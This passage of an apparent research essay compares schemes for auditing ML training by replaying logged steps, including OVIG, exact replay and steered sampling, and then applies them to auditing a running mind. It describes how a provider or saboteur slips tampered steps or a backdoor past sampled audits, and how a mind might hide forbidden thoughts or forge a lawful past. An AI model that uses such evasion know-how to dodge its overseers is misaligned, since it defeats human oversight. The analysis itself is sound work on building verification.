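*OVIG* also allows a tolerance, but it compares gradients instead of weights. Proof-of-learning reduces the difference between two sets of weights to one number, which can hide a large change to a few of them. In *OVIG*, a committee replays a segment and then computes gradients on the same batch at both the replayed and the recorded weights. It takes the difference between the two gradients for every weight, or for a random sample of weights. Every part of the spread of these differences, from smallest to largest, has to stay below a limit, which comes from honest replays on ten kinds of graphics processor and includes a safety factor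 of three.

The tests covered a language model with four billion parameters, an older text model, an image classifier and an image generator. The cheats included leaving out a tenth of a batch and using lower precision than promised. None of the cheats succeeded on the segments that the committee opened, where the differences averaged at least 700 times the limit.

In a harder test, an attacker who knew the limit pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the limit allowed. With no check, this changed 86% of the targeted answers of the language model. With the *OVIG* limit it changed none, whether segments were one step long or 2,000. A simple distance check, like the one in proof-of-learning, also stopped the attack on the language model when segments were one step long, but at 2,000 steps every attack got through. On the image classifier, 60% of attacks got through this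 simple check even when segments were one step long.

These figures apply only to the segments that are opened. The headline overhead, 14.3% more computing than unaudited training, is for a million-step run that trains a small part of the language model. A five-member committee opens 25 of the run's 500 segments, so a provider who tampers with one segment has a 95% chance of escaping detection. *OVIG* relies on deposits to discourage this. In its example, the provider must deposit about $490 when the committee opens 5% of the segments, and about $2,440 when it opens 1%. The scheme also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that providers care about money.

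Honest trainers can also fail the check. When the researchers set the limit on one dataset and used it on another, up to 1.1% of honest segments failed. At that rate, if failures were independent, an audit that opened 25 segments would reject about a quarter of honest runs.

#### Exact replay of training

By November 2026, an exact match had become practical in some settings. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched the record bit for bit. In the models they compared, accuracy differed from that of ordinary training by at most about 0.01 percentage points, a great improvement on the deterministic mode of 2021.

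The verifier needs the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer. It also needs the complete saved state, which proof-of-learning didn't require. The method slows training even if no one audits the run. For a seven-billion-parameter model, training took 13% longer with short texts and 50% longer with long ones. Nearly all of the extra time came from making the arithmetic repeatable, and very little from hashing and saving.

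### Steering part of the sample

A uniform draw selects steps without using any information in the log. An auditor would like to check odd-looking steps first, which was the idea behind replaying the largest updates. ReplayAudit, the steered audit by Xia and colleagues, keeps some of that benefit while still choosing part of the sample at random.

The auditor scores each step from the figures that the provider has reported and sealed. Let d be the change in the model's error since the previous step and u the size of the update:

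score = |d − median of d| / spread of d + |u − median of u| / spread of u.

The spread is the typical distance from the median, so a high score marks a step that differs a lot from the others. The auditor draws 80% of the sample at random from the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest from all the steps not yet drawn. The scores affect only which steps the auditor checks. To judge a step, the auditor replays it and requires an exact match.

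In a live test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and falsified three of them. The provider reported a false error at step 19, reported a false update size at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps. The first seven passed, but step 35 failed because the provider had reported an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085. The auditor stopped there, after 145 seconds. The training had taken 363 seconds. The other two false steps failed when Xia and colleagues checked them directly.

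#### When steering saves time

The savings of 49% and 67% and the increase of 38% mentioned earlier come from 100-step runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the samples used for these figures, each just large enough to have at least a 90% chance of including a false step.

| Violation | False steps | In the unusual group | Uniform sample | Steered sample | Change in audit time |
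|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high | 5 | 2 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high | 10 | 5 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Skipped updates | 5 | 0 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

In the first row, steering sends ten of the 12 draws to the unusual group, which has 15 steps, two of them false. All ten miss both false steps with probability C(13, 10)/C(15, 10), or 9.5%. The other two draws miss all five false steps 89% of the time. Multiplying these gives an 8.5% chance of missing every false step.

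In the last row, the skipped updates looked normal, so the auditor had no chance of finding one among the 15 unusual steps. After checking all 15, the auditor needed 31 more draws from the remaining 85 steps.

Audit time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of draws. In the first case, the sample shrank by 68% but the time fell by only 49%. To check one step, the auditor has to start from the last saved state, which may be several steps earlier. Checking the change in the error can also mean replaying the steps before that state.

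A real auditor might not get these savings, because Xia and colleagues chose the sample sizes using the positions of the false steps, which an auditor wouldn't know. All the timings also come from audits of one honest run. Results for longer runs were equally mixed. Over 200 steps, auditing for the learning-rate cheat took 19 steered draws instead of 74 uniform ones in each of three runs. Auditing for skipped updates took 92, 33 and 92 steered draws.

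Steering draws toward the unusual group is therefore risky when the auditor doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect. If the auditor makes 12 steered draws and the provider keeps all five false steps out of that group, only two draws can hit them. The chance of success falls to 11%, compared with 48% for 12 uniform draws. With a sample of four or fewer, rounding sends every draw to the unusual group, which makes the audit nearly as predictable as the 2021 rule. A direct hit then can't catch a provider who keeps false steps out of that group.

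### Training compared with a mind

The experiments on training support three features of the audit described so far. The first is unpredictable selection. An overseer can target the seconds in which a mind's state changed the most or its behaviour seemed strange, but should still choose a large part of the sample at random, because the mind can work out which seconds will be targeted and keep them clean.

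Sealing first matters for the same reason, but the design in *SciCheck* can lose the benefit before the run ends. The scientist seals each epoch and then learns which of its segments the verifier wants to check. Once all ten draws have appeared, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The proposed fix is to select each segment independently, as already suggested for daily or hourly sealing.

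Fang and colleagues got invalid logs past a verifier that replayed every step. An overseer with a loose tolerance could therefore replay a full year of a mind's computation and still accept an invalid log, which strengthens the case for exact checks. Exact replay now works for fine-tuning when the trainer and the verifier use matching machines, but nobody knows whether it would work for a mind's whole program.

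#### How much of the record a cheat has to touch

The encouraging detection rates don't carry over. As with AI services, they depend on cheats who want to save computing and so have to falsify a lot of steps. This table assumes a uniform draw and that every opened false segment fails its check:

| Audit | Segments opened | Chance of catching one false segment | Chance if a tenth are false |
|---|---|---|---|
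| Zhao and colleagues, with ten checks | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 65% |
| *OVIG* | 25 of 500 | 5% | 93% |
| *SciCheck*, image classifier | 10 of 83 | 12% | 70% |
| A mind's year | 1,000 of 31,536,000 | 0.003% | Over 99.99% |

A mind that spent a tenth of its year on forbidden thoughts would almost certainly fail the audit, but a forbidden thought may take only an hour or a second. An hour is the same share of a year as nine steps are of the 78,000-step run on CIFAR-10, and skipping nine steps would save a cheat almost no computation. To have the same chance of catching one forbidden second as *SciCheck* gives of catching one false segment, 12%, the overseer would have to check about 3.8 million of the year's seconds.

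Of the problems in auditing training, sabotage most resembles the problem of auditing a mind. In one *OVIG* experiment, tampering with 100 of 10,000 steps changed a chosen answer and barely affected the model's general accuracy. If 100 tampered steps fell within one segment of the million-step run, the audit would miss them 95% of the time. Deposits deter a provider who wants to be paid, but a saboteur may value the backdoor more than the deposit.

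#### What happens after the run

Training is easier to audit because it ends in a model, and the customer can wait for the audit result before using or paying for it. If a segment fails, the customer can discard the model and retrain from the last good checkpoint.

*OVIG* also requires the first recorded state to match the agreed starting model and the last to match the model that the provider delivers. A mind that is still running at the end of the year has no delivered model to compare with the record, so an overseer would have to inspect the machine to confirm that the last recorded state matches the running mind.

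The open question about forged logs has a counterpart for minds. A mind that wants to hide an hour of its past before it seals its trace must find a lawful past that leads to its present state, much as a thief must find a valid training route to a finished model. If minds behave like the models in Fang's experiment, where different random choices led to very different weights, such a past would be extremely hard to find. The mind could still rerun its life from before that hour, as described earlier, but it would probably end up in a different state and lose some of its current memories, whereas a forger of training logs loses nothing comparable.

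The remedies for a failed check also differ. Returning a model to its last good checkpoint wastes some computation, but doing the same to a mind would erase everything it had experienced since, including what it had learned and promised, and would not help anyone it had already made suffer.
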